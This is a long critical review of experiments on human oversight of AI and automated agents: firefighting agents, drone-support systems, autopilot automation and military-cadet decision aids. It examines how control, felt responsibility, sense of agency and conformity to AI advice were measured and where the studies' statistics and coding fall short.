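The article does not make clear what these numbers represent. They add up to 24, but there were only 22 interviewees, so at least one person must have given more than one reason. The article also does not state how the researchers chose the interviewees or how many came from each group. Five reasons from the group that received no additional information would be a lot if four of its members were interviewed, but few if ten were.

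Verhagen and colleagues treat the frequent mention of control and responsibility as support for their view that potential consequences remind people of their *forward-looking responsibility*, their duty to make sure that things turn out well. The table supports this only weakly. Control and responsibility account for five of the ten reasons given by people who saw potential consequences, and for a similar share, four of nine, among people who saw feature contributions. Yet only the people who saw potential consequences stepped in more often than those given no additional information. If talk of responsibility explained why people intervened, the feature contributions should have had a similar effect.

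The group without additional information stands out more because it gave no reasons of this kind. Perhaps seeing any chart makes people think harder about whether a decision belongs to a human. But this group gave only five reasons, and moving one answer to another category would remove the contrast between "none" and "some".

The timing of the interviews may also have affected the reasons people gave. Participants were interviewed at the end of the session, after they had twice filled in questionnaires about trust, control and responsibility. One question was how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes. Someone who has just answered that question may use the word "responsible" to explain a decision she made quickly for some other reason. This cannot explain the differences between the groups, because everyone answered the same questionnaires and the people without additional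 information still gave no reasons about control or responsibility. But it could have raised the number of such reasons in the other two groups.

Participants also had to remember why they had acted, sometimes about half an hour earlier, and they had responded to about 26 allocations in the meantime. The health professionals in the hospital simulation thought aloud while they worked, which leaves less time to invent a tidy explanation. But thinking aloud takes attention and could have changed how people responded to the firefighting agents. A compromise would be to replay a few of each participant's interventions after the task and ask about each one.

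### Two readings of one answer

One participant who had seen the potential consequences took a decision back from the agent "because an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Verhagen and colleagues quote this answer right after the counts for that group but don't say which category it belongs to.

A semantic code might be "agents should not make sensitive decisions", which fits under the theme of human control and responsibility. The participant is stating a general principle about who should decide, not complaining about what this agent did.

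A second reader could reasonably put the answer under agent capability and alignment. The participant may think that agents should stay away from sensitive decisions because they are bad at them, which is a belief about capability. Or they may object that this agent kept a decision they would have given to a human, which is a problem of alignment because the agent's allocations did not match the participant's values.

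A follow-up question could have established whether the participant would have left the decision to an agent that never made mistakes. If so, the objection was to the agent's capability; if not, the participant probably believes that some decisions belong to people however good the agent is. A designer would need to know this because a more reliable agent would satisfy only a participant who objected to its capability.

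Even the obvious category is broader than the participant's answer, because it combines control with responsibility and the participant doesn't mention being responsible for anything. Combining them makes it impossible to tell whether people stepped in because they wanted to make the decision or because they expected to answer for it. A person can have one reason without the other. For example, an operator may feel responsible for a rescue and still leave it to the agent because she thinks it is more likely to succeed.

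The second quoted answer comes from a participant who received no additional information. This person "did not understand how the sensitivity was calculated" and therefore judged in each situation whether it was appropriate for the agent to decide. Verhagen and colleagues first present the answer as a reason for taking decisions back, but in their discussion they use it to illustrate that people may lack the understanding to intervene confidently. The participant seems to have responded to the lack of explanation by relying more on personal judgement, which is closer to the opposite.

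Two quotations are too few to show how the researchers distinguished their categories. The article's appendix contains the survey questions but no interview questions, transcripts or list of codes. Verhagen and colleagues also do not say how many people did the coding. They stored the study's anonymous data in a research repository, but figshare's page for Ruben Verhagen lists no dataset from this experiment.

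Coded interviews can be published without exposing the people interviewed. *Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025), a dataset from the same university, lists the reasons that experts on automated vehicles gave in interviews for preferring certain manoeuvres in ethically difficult everyday situations. It also includes Cohen's kappa values and an analysis of saturation, the point where further interviews stop producing new themes. The researchers left out the audio recordings for ethical and legal reasons and replaced or removed identifying details. If the same material were available for the firefighting interviews, other researchers could at least check whether they would sort the answers similarly.

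### Why participants left the agent alone

When participants accepted an agent's allocations, they mostly said they did so because they trusted it. They saw the agents as competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanation they had received. Verhagen and colleagues give no counts for these reasons.

Participants usually left sensitive decisions to the more autonomous agent. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that participants struggled to act on their responsibility, but the interviews better fit the explanation that many saw no need to act. This doesn't prove they were right to trust the agent, and the researchers also mention too much trust as a possible cause.

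These answers may be unreliable, however. "Competent", "predictable" and "ethical" all appear in the trust questionnaire that participants had just completed twice. Participants may have repeated those words, or the researchers may have used them to label less specific remarks. People may also prefer to say that they trusted the agent rather than admit that they missed a message or were too busy to read it.

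The reported reasons also group together leaving routine decisions to the agent and failing to intervene when the researchers' rule required it. Verhagen's dissertation recommends interviews partly to find out why people miss required interventions, so that designers can, for instance, change how a robot communicates if many operators are overloaded. Interviewers would have to ask about particular decisions to learn this, because a general statement of trust may accurately describe how someone handled the routine decisions but not how they handled the single decision that mattered.

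### Which agent participants preferred

After the final questionnaires, participants answered two open questions. They wrote whether they had observed a difference between Brutus and Titus and what it was, and then which of the two they would choose in real life and why.

Only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed that the agents differed in how they allocated decisions, although one agent left 70.62 per cent of decisions to the human and the other left 18.58 per cent. With about 13 allocations in a task, that is roughly nine decisions for the human in one task and two or three in the other. Participants may have attributed the change to the fire rather than the agent, because the buildings were different and they knew the number of victims in advance in only one of them.

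The percentage also depends on what counts as noticing. "Titus asked me to decide more often" clearly counts, but "Titus was more careful" might not. Verhagen and colleagues do not report the rule they used. Because they present the result as a share of participants, two coders with a codebook would have been the better choice.

Of the 38 people who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. A sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if people had no overall preference. It leaves out the five people with no preference and treats the other 33 choices as fair coin tosses. The probability of 22 or more heads is 0.040, and including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to 0.080.

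This p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05. If one person had switched to the less autonomous agent, the split would have been 23 to 10 and the p-value 0.035. The one-sided value of 0.040 is arguably appropriate because Verhagen and colleagues expected people to prefer the less autonomous agent, but none of their eight preregistered predictions was about which agent participants would choose. The result is more informative as a range. Among people like these who noticed the difference and had a preference, the share who favour the less autonomous agent could plausibly be from about 50 to 80 per cent.

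Of the 72 participants, 38 noticed the difference between the agents, and 22 of those 38 preferred the less autonomous one. In their discussion, Verhagen and colleagues cite "the 57.89% of participants who preferred the less autonomous agent" to support the claim that people want more involvement. That percentage leaves out the 34 participants who did not notice the difference, and the article does not report what they chose. The 22 are 31 per cent of the whole sample.

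Leaving out those 34 people is understandable, because someone who saw no difference between the agents can hardly have chosen one for its level of autonomy. Their choices would still be a useful comparison. If they also favoured the less autonomous agent by two to one, something other than a conscious wish for involvement would probably explain the preference. The 38 who did notice could include a disproportionate number of people who want to be involved, because someone who likes making decisions is more likely to realise that an agent has stopped asking her.

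Participants could also have picked the less autonomous agent for reasons other than wanting to be involved, such as because it seemed more ethical or because they happened to do better in that building. The second half of the question, about why they would choose it, should have revealed these reasons. Verhagen and colleagues report only the choices, although the reasons would be the most direct evidence for their claim.

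The participants' ratings of the allocations support the claim better than their choices do, because the ratings come from the full sample, whether or not people noticed a difference between the agents. Together, the ratings and choices make it likely that people on average preferred the less autonomous of these two agents. But a third of those who noticed the difference and had a preference wanted the agent that made most of the decisions itself. A fire brigade might therefore do better to let each operator adjust the threshold, within limits, than to set one level of involvement for everybody.

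## Responsibility when a machine advises, decides or limits the options

The firefighting interviews did not establish whether people who have less control also feel less responsible. In two experiments with simulated drones, participants reported how responsible they felt. In one, people whose support system left them a single action felt much less responsible for a crash than people who could choose between two or more. The other found no detectable difference in people's sense of their own responsibility between when an expert advised them and when the expert made a decision they could veto. Both results make sense if people judge their responsibility by what they can choose rather than by their official role. But people can be wrong about what their choices could have achieved, so a responsibility rating is a risky substitute for a measure of control.

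### An overseer with six, four, two or one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee an autonomous delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos from the simulated drone's camera, along with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone got into trouble, for example because a propeller stopped or trees blocked its path. The video disappeared ten seconds later, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place.

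A simulated support system greyed out the actions it did not recommend, and participants could not select them. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one. In the first nine trials, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports other results from the same participants. It explains that the wrong actions left available to the groups with two and four options were those that people in an earlier study had chosen most often, so they were tempting mistakes.

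Participants could also reject every action, but that would not save the drone. They did so 44 or 50 times in roughly 2,700 decisions, depending on which reported figures one uses.

Restricting people's options worked as a safety measure only when it left them a single option. People in that group decided faster and saved the drone more often than everyone else, which is unsurprising because the system had made the choice for them. Faas and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between the groups with two, four and six options.

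### A crash that nobody could prevent

Faas and colleagues present the experiment as a study of support that sometimes errs, but the support erred only in the tenth trial, when no action could have saved the drone. The system's recommendation failed, but the system had not hidden a better option. The experiment included no trial in which the system greyed out the one action that would have worked. An overseer in that situation would have much better grounds for refusing the blame.

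After this crash, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, then rated the same statement about the system and its developer. Faas and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and checks whether the ranks differ between groups. Dividing the test statistic, H, by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that the number of options accounts for.

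| Rating | Test | Share of variation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | H = 98.87, p < 0.001 | 36% | Lower with one option than with two, four or six |
| System's responsibility | H = 11.35, p < 0.01 | 4% | One option differs from six, direction unclear |
| Developer's responsibility | Not significant | – | No difference detected |
| Own causal role | H = 58.58, p < 0.001 | 21% | Lower with one option |
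| Own knowledge | H = 18.56, p < 0.001 | 7% | Lower with one option |
| Own autonomy, over all trials | H = 38.35, p < 0.001 | 14% | Lower with one option than with two, four or six |

People with two options felt much more responsible than people with only one. People with six options did not feel detectably more responsible than those with two.

The effect on the system's responsibility is harder to interpret. Faas and colleagues write only that these ratings "varied more" with one option than with six, and they state in their abstract that judgements of the system did not change between groups. The reported statistics don't show whether the ratings rose, which would mean people with one option were shifting some blame to the machine, or merely spread out, which would mean people disagreed more about how much blame it deserved.

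In either case the effect is small compared with the drop in people's own responsibility, and the developer's rating did not detectably change. Although the ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, most of the responsibility that the overseers with one option declined seems not to have gone to the system or its developer. Participants may have had someone else in mind, such as the company that operated the drone, but nobody asked them.

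Participants held the system about as responsible as its developer, and Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that people treated the system as a moral agent. The wording of the statements makes that doubtful, because none contains the word "moral" and someone can call an icy road responsible for a crash without thinking that roads have duties.

### What people thought they had caused and understood

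Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. Faas and colleagues therefore also asked participants whether they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and whether they could have foreseen it and understood why it happened. Participants with only one option gave lower ratings on both.

This suggests that participants really felt less responsible and believed that less of the crash was their doing, rather than just making excuses. We cannot tell from the ratings whether one belief led to the other, though, because participants gave them in the same questionnaire, and "I caused the drone to crash" means almost the same as "I was responsible for the crash".

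The lower knowledge ratings are a little puzzling, since every group saw the same videos and readings. Perhaps people with one option studied them less closely because they had nothing to decide. Their system had also been right nine times in a row, so most of them saw their first crash on the tenth trial, which must have surprised them.

By contrast, participants who could choose between two options had often crashed the drone in earlier trials by picking the wrong one. When it crashed again in the tenth trial, they had good reason to think they had made the same mistake. But they could not have prevented this last crash, so those who agreed that they could have were accepting responsibility for something they could not have changed.

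After every decision, participants also answered open questions about which information they had considered, why the other actions were less suitable, and whether they would have chosen any of them. Faas and colleagues used the answers to check that people stayed engaged, understood the task and did not choose at random. They did not code the answers for reasons related to responsibility, so the answers do not explain why people with one option felt less responsible.

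The questions may even have strengthened the effect. Someone with one option had to consider ten times whether she would have preferred an action that she could not select. In the 2024 paper by Faas and colleagues, the groups rated their autonomy much the same after the first decision, but by the last one, people with one option had fallen between half a point and one point below the others on a seven-point scale. Repeated experience of the restriction could explain this on its own, and only running the experiment without the questions would show how much they contributed.

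### A human or an AI expert, advising or deciding

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that varied the overseer's role but not the options. Its 428 participants played drone operators making life-and-death decisions. In the rescue version, toxic gas is spreading from a chemical factory, and the drone can bring gas masks to only one place. In the defence version, a terrorist drone with a bomb is approaching a full football stadium, and the participant must choose where to shoot it down, knowing that people on the ground may die.

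Each decision had three options, which differed in the number of people affected and the probability of saving or killing them. For example, a participant in the rescue version might choose between an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 per cent chance of saving 87 and a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves about 28 people on average, while each of the others saves about 44. Reasonable people can disagree about such a choice, and Tolmeijer and colleagues selected the scenarios that had divided people most in a pretest.

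Participants made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order, and had 30 seconds for each. Both experts were characters in the simulation and gave equally good suggestions. Each favoured the surest option twice and the option with the best average result twice. The experts only advised some participants, but for others they made decisions that the participant could veto.

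The advising and deciding roles were more alike than they sound, because in both, the expert's choice stood unless the participant actively picked another option. All participants also learned during training that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they held everyone involved for the "collateral damage". They held themselves equally responsible whether they had worked with the human or the AI (t = 0.08, p = 0.94). On average, they rated the human expert 4.39, the AI 2.64, the AI's programmer 3.69 and its seller 3.81. The questionnaire may explain part of the gap between the human expert and the AI, because participants could blame the AI's programmer or seller for its suggestions, but the list included no employer or teacher for the human expert.

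The expert's role did not detectably change how responsible participants felt or how responsible they held either expert. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that it affected only the programmer's rating (F = 5.83, p = 0.016). But they give average ratings of 3.69 when the AI advised and 3.70 when it decided, so the effect can hardly matter in practice.

### Trust in the experts and reliance on them

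Participants trusted the AI's abilities more than the human's (5.66 against 5.15) but its morality less (4.46 against 5.00). They could also mark a word as not fitting, and on average about 121 people did this for each moral word, such as "sincere", when rating the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. The averages exclude these answers, so the AI's 4.46 comes only from people who thought moral words could apply to it.

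People followed the AI even though they had less moral trust in it. In the first two decisions, about half of the participants switched away from the expert's choice, whether the expert was human or AI. In the last two, 46 and 43 per cent switched away from the human's choice, compared with 39 and 38 per cent for the AI's. Tolmeijer and colleagues suspect that people gave more weight to the AI's competence, since neither expert made an obvious mistake. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to reliance (p = 0.068).

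People who worked with a deciding expert could still choose any of the three options, and their high rate of switching also shows that the veto was more than a formality.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that the level of control may matter less than the debate about AI assumes, provided that a human is responsible in the end. Their experiment varied autonomy too little to test this well. They concede that the change was subtle and that removing the human's say altogether could have a substantial effect. The drone overseers with only one option had almost no say, and they felt far less responsible.

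### What later work found about AI advisers

Tolmeijer and colleagues published their results several months before ChatGPT appeared, and people's attitudes to AI may have changed since. Their finding on moral trust has some support from a later study led by the University of Kent, which found that people preferred human advisers on moral dilemmas even when an AI gave the same advice (reported by Shryock in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*).

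The closest comparison for responsibility is an experiment with real money, reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025). Participants chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. A sample of 633 Americans then judged these decisions and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

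The judges held selfish decision-makers somewhat more responsible if the advice had come from an AI, which means they assigned less of the responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. This agrees with the AI expert's lower rating in 2022. But punishment depended on the content of the advice, not on whether it came from a human or an AI. For a selfish choice after selfish advice, the judges spent an average of 4.35 points on punishment if the adviser was human and 4.33 if it was an AI, compared with 5.41 if there had been no advice.

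Leib and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who received advice felt they shared responsibility with the adviser to the same degree whether it was a human or an AI. Participants in the 2022 experiment likewise took the same responsibility with either expert. So the type of adviser seems to affect how people rate the adviser's responsibility more than how they rate their own.

### Ratings that follow the options

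In Faas and colleagues' experiment, everyone had the same job, and people's sense of responsibility fell when only one option was left. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' experiment, the job changed from taking advice to supervising a decider, but everyone kept three options, and responsibility did not detectably change. Together, the results suggest that people's sense of responsibility depends more on having a choice than on their role.

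This is an inference from two experiments that differed in many other ways. Telling participants that they are ultimately responsible may keep their ratings high whatever options they have. A better test would vary both the options and this instruction in the same task, so that only some of the overseers with one option are told they bear final responsibility.

If the inference is right, a person's job title is a poor guide to how she will see her part in a decision. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every intensive-care placement but gives her software that shows only one available bed for each patient. She formally decides every case, but she can only approve the placement or leave the patient without a bed, and she may well feel that the outcome has little to do with her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related argument that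 a system can change an operator's attention and confidence, and so her judgement, while she remains formally responsible for the final decision.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers could remove bad options without reducing the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also note that someone could abuse this by adding pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible but give them no real influence. They write that if a system left only one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would be ineffective and holding the human responsible would be unreasonable.

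That nearly describes their own two-option group, who had one action that worked and one that did not in the first nine trials. Faas and colleagues could answer that the wrong action was plausible, so choosing between the two took some thought. But in the last trial neither action worked, and people with two options still felt about as responsible as people with six. A designer who wanted overseers to accept the blame for a system's failures might need to add only one ineffective option.

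### Can a responsibility rating stand in for a judgement of control?

Asking people how responsible they feel is quick, and the control score in the firefighting study already includes such ratings. If these ratings rose and fell with people's judgements of control, researchers could often do without a separate measure of control.

The drone experiment offers some support for this. Ratings of responsibility, causal role and autonomy all dropped for people with one option. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, provide more direct evidence. They define a person's responsibility in a task shared with a system as the share of her actions that the system's output does not explain:

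responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once you know the system's output. (This H is not the test statistic in the table.) Suppose an inspector rejects half of all parts, so H(X) is 1 bit. Her responsibility is 0 if she always copies the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if she ignores it. If she follows it nine times out of ten, whether it recommends accepting or rejecting a part, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and her responsibility is 0.47.

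In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer found that this measure correlated strongly with people's own ratings of their contribution. The one systematic exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a much better system and took on more responsibility than they should have. The low ratings from drone overseers who had only one option also fit the formula, because the system's output determined nearly everything they did.

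However, Douer and Meyer asked people about their contribution, which is closer to control than moral responsibility is. In the final drone crash, nobody in any group could have saved the drone, yet the responsibility ratings differed greatly between groups. A researcher who treated these ratings as a measure of control would wrongly conclude that people with two options had much more control over the crash than people with one.

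The ratings could plausibly still reflect how much control people thought they had, which would support the substitution. Faas and colleagues could have tested this, because they also asked participants whether they felt in control of the crash, but they do not report the answers. They have published their data, so other researchers could check how closely the two ratings agree, especially within each group, where everyone had the same number of options.

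Even a close match in that task might not hold elsewhere, because people can accept responsibility for things they do not control at the time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She sets its rules beforehand and reviews its work afterwards, since approving every message would defeat the agent's purpose. They argue that she must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

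Suppose the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist while she is in a meeting. She might rate her responsibility for that message 7 out of 7 and her control over it 1. Baum and colleagues would say that she exercised a kind of control when she wrote the rules. If she were asked about control over the whole arrangement, her two ratings might be much closer. But most of the questionnaires in these experiments are about decisions that people make within seconds, and for those her responsibility rating would be a badly misleading measure of her control.

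Observers' ratings are even less suitable, because people who blame the driver of a partly automated car may not know what the driver was able to do.

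## Felt control when a machine acts or its effects come late

Psychologists who study control often measure the *sense of agency*, which is narrower than responsibility. It is the experience of causing an action and, through it, some effect in the world. In a simulated flight task, people's sense of agency weakened as an autopilot did more of the work, even when they still pressed the final button themselves. Other results are harder to interpret. Explanations helped people predict what a rescue robot would do but did not make them feel more in control of it, and some people who followed a machine's moral reasoning said the decision was entirely their own.

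### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they feel that they caused something. But their answers may not describe what they felt. Someone who watched a machine do everything can work out that she caused nothing, whatever it felt like, and people may claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones.

Researchers can measure felt control indirectly, by having people estimate the time between an action and its effect. People judge this interval to be shorter when the action is voluntary than when it is involuntary, which psychologists call *intentional binding*. Suppose a tone sounds 500 milliseconds after a woman presses a button, and she estimates the interval at 350 milliseconds. The binding is 500 − 350 = 150 milliseconds. If she estimates the same interval at 450 milliseconds when a machine helps her, the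 binding is only 50 milliseconds, and researchers infer that she felt less like the cause. People misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so researchers compare conditions rather than rely on a single figure.

Both measures are about particular actions, so they don't capture the control a person can feel over a whole task from being able to step in. A doctor may feel in control of a ward because she could overrule the agent at any time, although she caused none of its placements.

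### The same button with less to decide

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory to supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft blocked the route, the participant or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. Participants worked at four levels of automation, in random order:

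- They chose, set and engaged the heading.
- The autopilot chose the heading, and they set and engaged it.
- The autopilot chose and set the heading, and they only engaged it.
- The autopilot did everything while they watched.

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message and a sound indicated whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

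With every step towards full automation, participants' estimates of the delay grew longer (F(3, 36) = 26.15, p < 0.01) and their ratings of control fell (F(3, 36) = 46.20, p < 0.01). At three of the four levels they pressed the same button at the end, so the differences between those levels must come from what they had done beforehand. Critics of autonomous weapons have long argued that pressing a button at a computer's prompt is not real control, and participants in this task did not feel much control when they did so.

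The fourth level is harder to compare with the others because participants who only watched had no button press to time from. They instead judged the interval from a green light and a sound, which may have lengthened their estimates for reasons unrelated to agency.

Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates with their agency ratings across the four levels of automation. The average correlation was −0.84, which they take as support for using binding to measure agency. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four levels. Ratings of boredom might have correlated with the time estimates just as well. A better test would be whether people who reported more agency at the same level of automation also gave shorter estimates.

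### Moral decisions with a machine's support

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) applied both kinds of measure to life-and-death decisions, whereas the flight task required no moral judgement. In this pilot study, 31 Belgian military cadets played drone operators who saw the positions of their allies and sometimes of an enemy. If they left an enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the morally difficult trials it might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. With a 30 per cent risk to 20 allies, for example, an attack would kill six of them on average, one more than holding fire.

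Every cadet worked with three kinds of support. The first only marked the danger zone around the enemy. The second added a scale showing the risk to allies, and the third replaced the scale with a recommendation to attack or not, based on which choice had the lower expected losses. The cadets made and confirmed each decision themselves, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the interval. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

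The average responsibility rating was 84 with the marked zone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the last two did not differ significantly. Binding did not detectably change (p = 0.495). Salatino and colleagues suggest that the three kinds of support were too similar to affect binding, or that binding and ratings reflect different mental processes.

Two other explanations seem at least as likely. The cadets' delays may have been too short to show an effect. Berberian and colleagues had found that automation affected time estimates at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds but not at 750, and two thirds of the cadets' delays were under 750 milliseconds, while the rest were 800. The cadets also rated responsibility, which is not the same as agency. A cadet can be sure that he gave the order and still feel that whoever designed the recommendation shares responsibility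 for it.

A follow-up by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), compared cadets' decisions without AI support to their decisions with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. The earlier experiment with human and AI experts could not have detected such a drop, because its participants always decided with an expert.

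### What intentional binding measures

The two studies of cadets gave opposite results on how moral difficulty affects the sense of agency. In the pilot, binding averaged 119 milliseconds in the morally difficult trials and about 146 in the others, which would mean that cadets felt less agency when allies were at risk. In the follow-up, cadets showed more agency on the indirect measure in morally difficult situations.

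A fault in the pilot may explain the difference, because its program did not guarantee that every type of trial had the same mix of delays. Salatino and colleagues subtracted each estimate from 500 milliseconds, the average delay, so a type of trial with too many 800-millisecond delays would seem to produce weaker binding. Such imbalances should mostly cancel out over 31 cadets if the program drew a new order for each one, but they might account for the whole difference if everyone had the same order.

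Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. Its defenders value it because people cannot easily adjust a time estimate to make a good impression, and Salatino and colleagues call it preferable to direct reports for this reason. Yet they also cite several studies in which binding and ratings did not match, and one that concluded that the two do not share the same processes. Distraction could affect the estimates too. The cadets took 4.6 seconds on average over a morally difficult decision and less than three seconds over the others. A cadet still thinking about the allies she may have killed could easily misjudge half a second.

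Ratings are therefore better evidence of when people *judge* that they have control. Binding may add something about experiences that people cannot or will not report, but its results conflict, so they are not grounds for rejecting what people say.

### Announcing what the machine will do

Automation may weaken the sense of agency partly because people cannot anticipate what the machine will do, so advance notice might help. Building on this idea, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues ran two experiments in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. They tested whether telling operators what a system was about to do would make them more willing to accept the system and improve their control and performance.

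Laboratory research on simpler actions gives some reason to expect this. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people reported more control over expected effects than over unexpected ones. Even when the effect was unexpected, they reported more control if a cue had made the action easier to choose.

Explaining a decision may work in a similar way. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* reports that people had a stronger sense of agency, more confidence and better results when a system gave additional information about its decision. Their sense of agency was also stronger when the system reduced the mental effort of deciding. Help with a decision can leave the choice to the person, which may explain why these results differ from those of the flight task, where every step of automation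 weakened the sense of agency. Salatino and colleagues mention an earlier study of pointing and clicking in which a computer could assist people up to a certain point without reducing their sense of control.

### Control that takes effect later

The delays in these experiments last seconds at most. In the hospital simulation, the health professionals set priorities that affected patients who arrived much later, and van der Waa and colleagues suspected that this delay was why setting priorities did not feel like control.

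A delay generally weakens the impression that one event caused another. But *Experience of delayed effects shapes sense of agency* points out that an energy-saving bulb can take seconds to brighten, and people who flip the switch still know they turned on the light. Berberian and colleagues likewise suggest that the best delay depends on the task. They compare this to how rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill, which they do best when the illness comes after a normal period of digestion rather than immediately. Perhaps people can feel in control despite a delay once they know when to expect the effects of their actions.

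In *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a Delft master's thesis that Verhagen co-supervised, Zhang (2022) tested whether explanations could make people feel more in control. The 34 participants led a simulated rescue team. They ranked characteristics of victims, such as age and vital signs, and chose which victims to favour on each. Then they watched a robot apply these priorities over three rounds. Half saw explanations of which victim the robot would rescue and which it would have rescued under different priorities. The other half saw no explanations.

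Zhang paused the task to ask participants what was happening and what would happen next. Participants with explanations answered 40 per cent of the questions about future events correctly, compared with 26 per cent for those without (p = 0.036). Felt control was almost the same, at 3.10 out of 5 with explanations and 3.12 without (p = 0.869).

Understanding the robot may still affect felt control. In Zhang's regression, participants who scored ten percentage points higher on the questions about predicting events reported 0.17 points more felt control on average. At that rate, the 14-percentage-point gain from the explanations would raise felt control by only about 0.23 points, which an experiment with 17 people in each group could easily miss.

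The questionnaire was not very precise either, since only one of its five statements was directly about feeling in control of the system. Another was about feeling responsible for the victims, and a third was about whether the robot's choices matched the participant's own thinking. The experiment also had no participants whose instructions took effect immediately, so it provides little evidence about the effect of delay itself.

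The participants' comments may be more informative than the averages. Six complained that they had too little to do, and one objected, "I could not override its choice of victim." The health professionals had made the same complaint about the deciding agent. But some of Zhang's participants felt in control because they saw the robot carry out their priorities, which none of the health professionals reported. Apparently, some people can feel in control when they set priorities in advance, even if they cannot override the machine.

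### Can a feeling support a theory of control?

This possibility matters to defenders of tracking and tracing, who hold that a person can control a system from a distance in space and time. Traditional accounts require someone to operate the system directly. Tiebosch (2021) looks for psychological evidence for the tracking and tracing view in *Meaningful Human Control and the Sense of Agency*, a bachelor's thesis at Nijmegen that Santoni de Sio co-supervised. Tiebosch argues that people's sense of agency persists or even grows when a task puts the goal ahead of feedback on each action, and that this supports the tracking condition. If people experience control through their more distant intentions, a theory that counts such intentions is less strange than it seems. Another Nijmegen thesis, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, makes much the same case.

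The argument is a reply to critics who say that control at a distance is too different from ordinary control to count as control. It cannot show that a particular system meets the tracking condition.

It is also hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's claim that tracking concerns normative reasons, the facts that really count in favour of an action. Goals and intentions are states of mind, so evidence about them supports the interpretation he rejects. The doctor whose laboratory swapped two blood samples might have a strong sense of agency when the agent gives the last bed to the woman, as the doctor intended, even though the man needed it more.

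### Following a machine and feeling like the author

People can also feel that a decision is theirs when someone or something else has shaped it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied how 165 people in Russia responded to 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save five. A control group answered without any influence. The other three groups, of 41 or 42 people each, first heard answers from one of these sources:

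- six supposed fellow participants on a video call, who were working for the researchers
- an AI that gave only brief answers
- an AI that added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning

In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers were designed to go against what most people would say. The "AI" was a set of recordings that an experimenter played.

Participants conformed more to the AI with reasoning than to the AI without it (a difference of 0.31 on the researchers' index, p = 0.001). Conformity to the AI with reasoning did not differ detectably from conformity to the human group (0.11, p = 0.604). However, Venerina and colleagues describe the index as the distance from the control group's answers while treating a smaller distance as more conformity. That makes sense only if they actually measured the distance from the scripted answers.

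Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI with reasoning and 0.8 per cent for the AI without it. Many people therefore agreed with the human group only in public, while those who heard the AI's reasoning nearly always gave the same answer in private. The groups did not differ on questionnaires about mood and mental effort.

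The researchers did not measure whether people felt that the decisions were their own. The evidence on this comes from 57 interviews across the three groups, which they offer as illustrations. One participant who had heard the AI's reasoning conceded that there was "something of a hint" in it but insisted that "the authorship was mine". Such remarks show that people can follow a machine and still feel that the decision is theirs, but not how many people do. Venerina and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Krügel and colleagues found that people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

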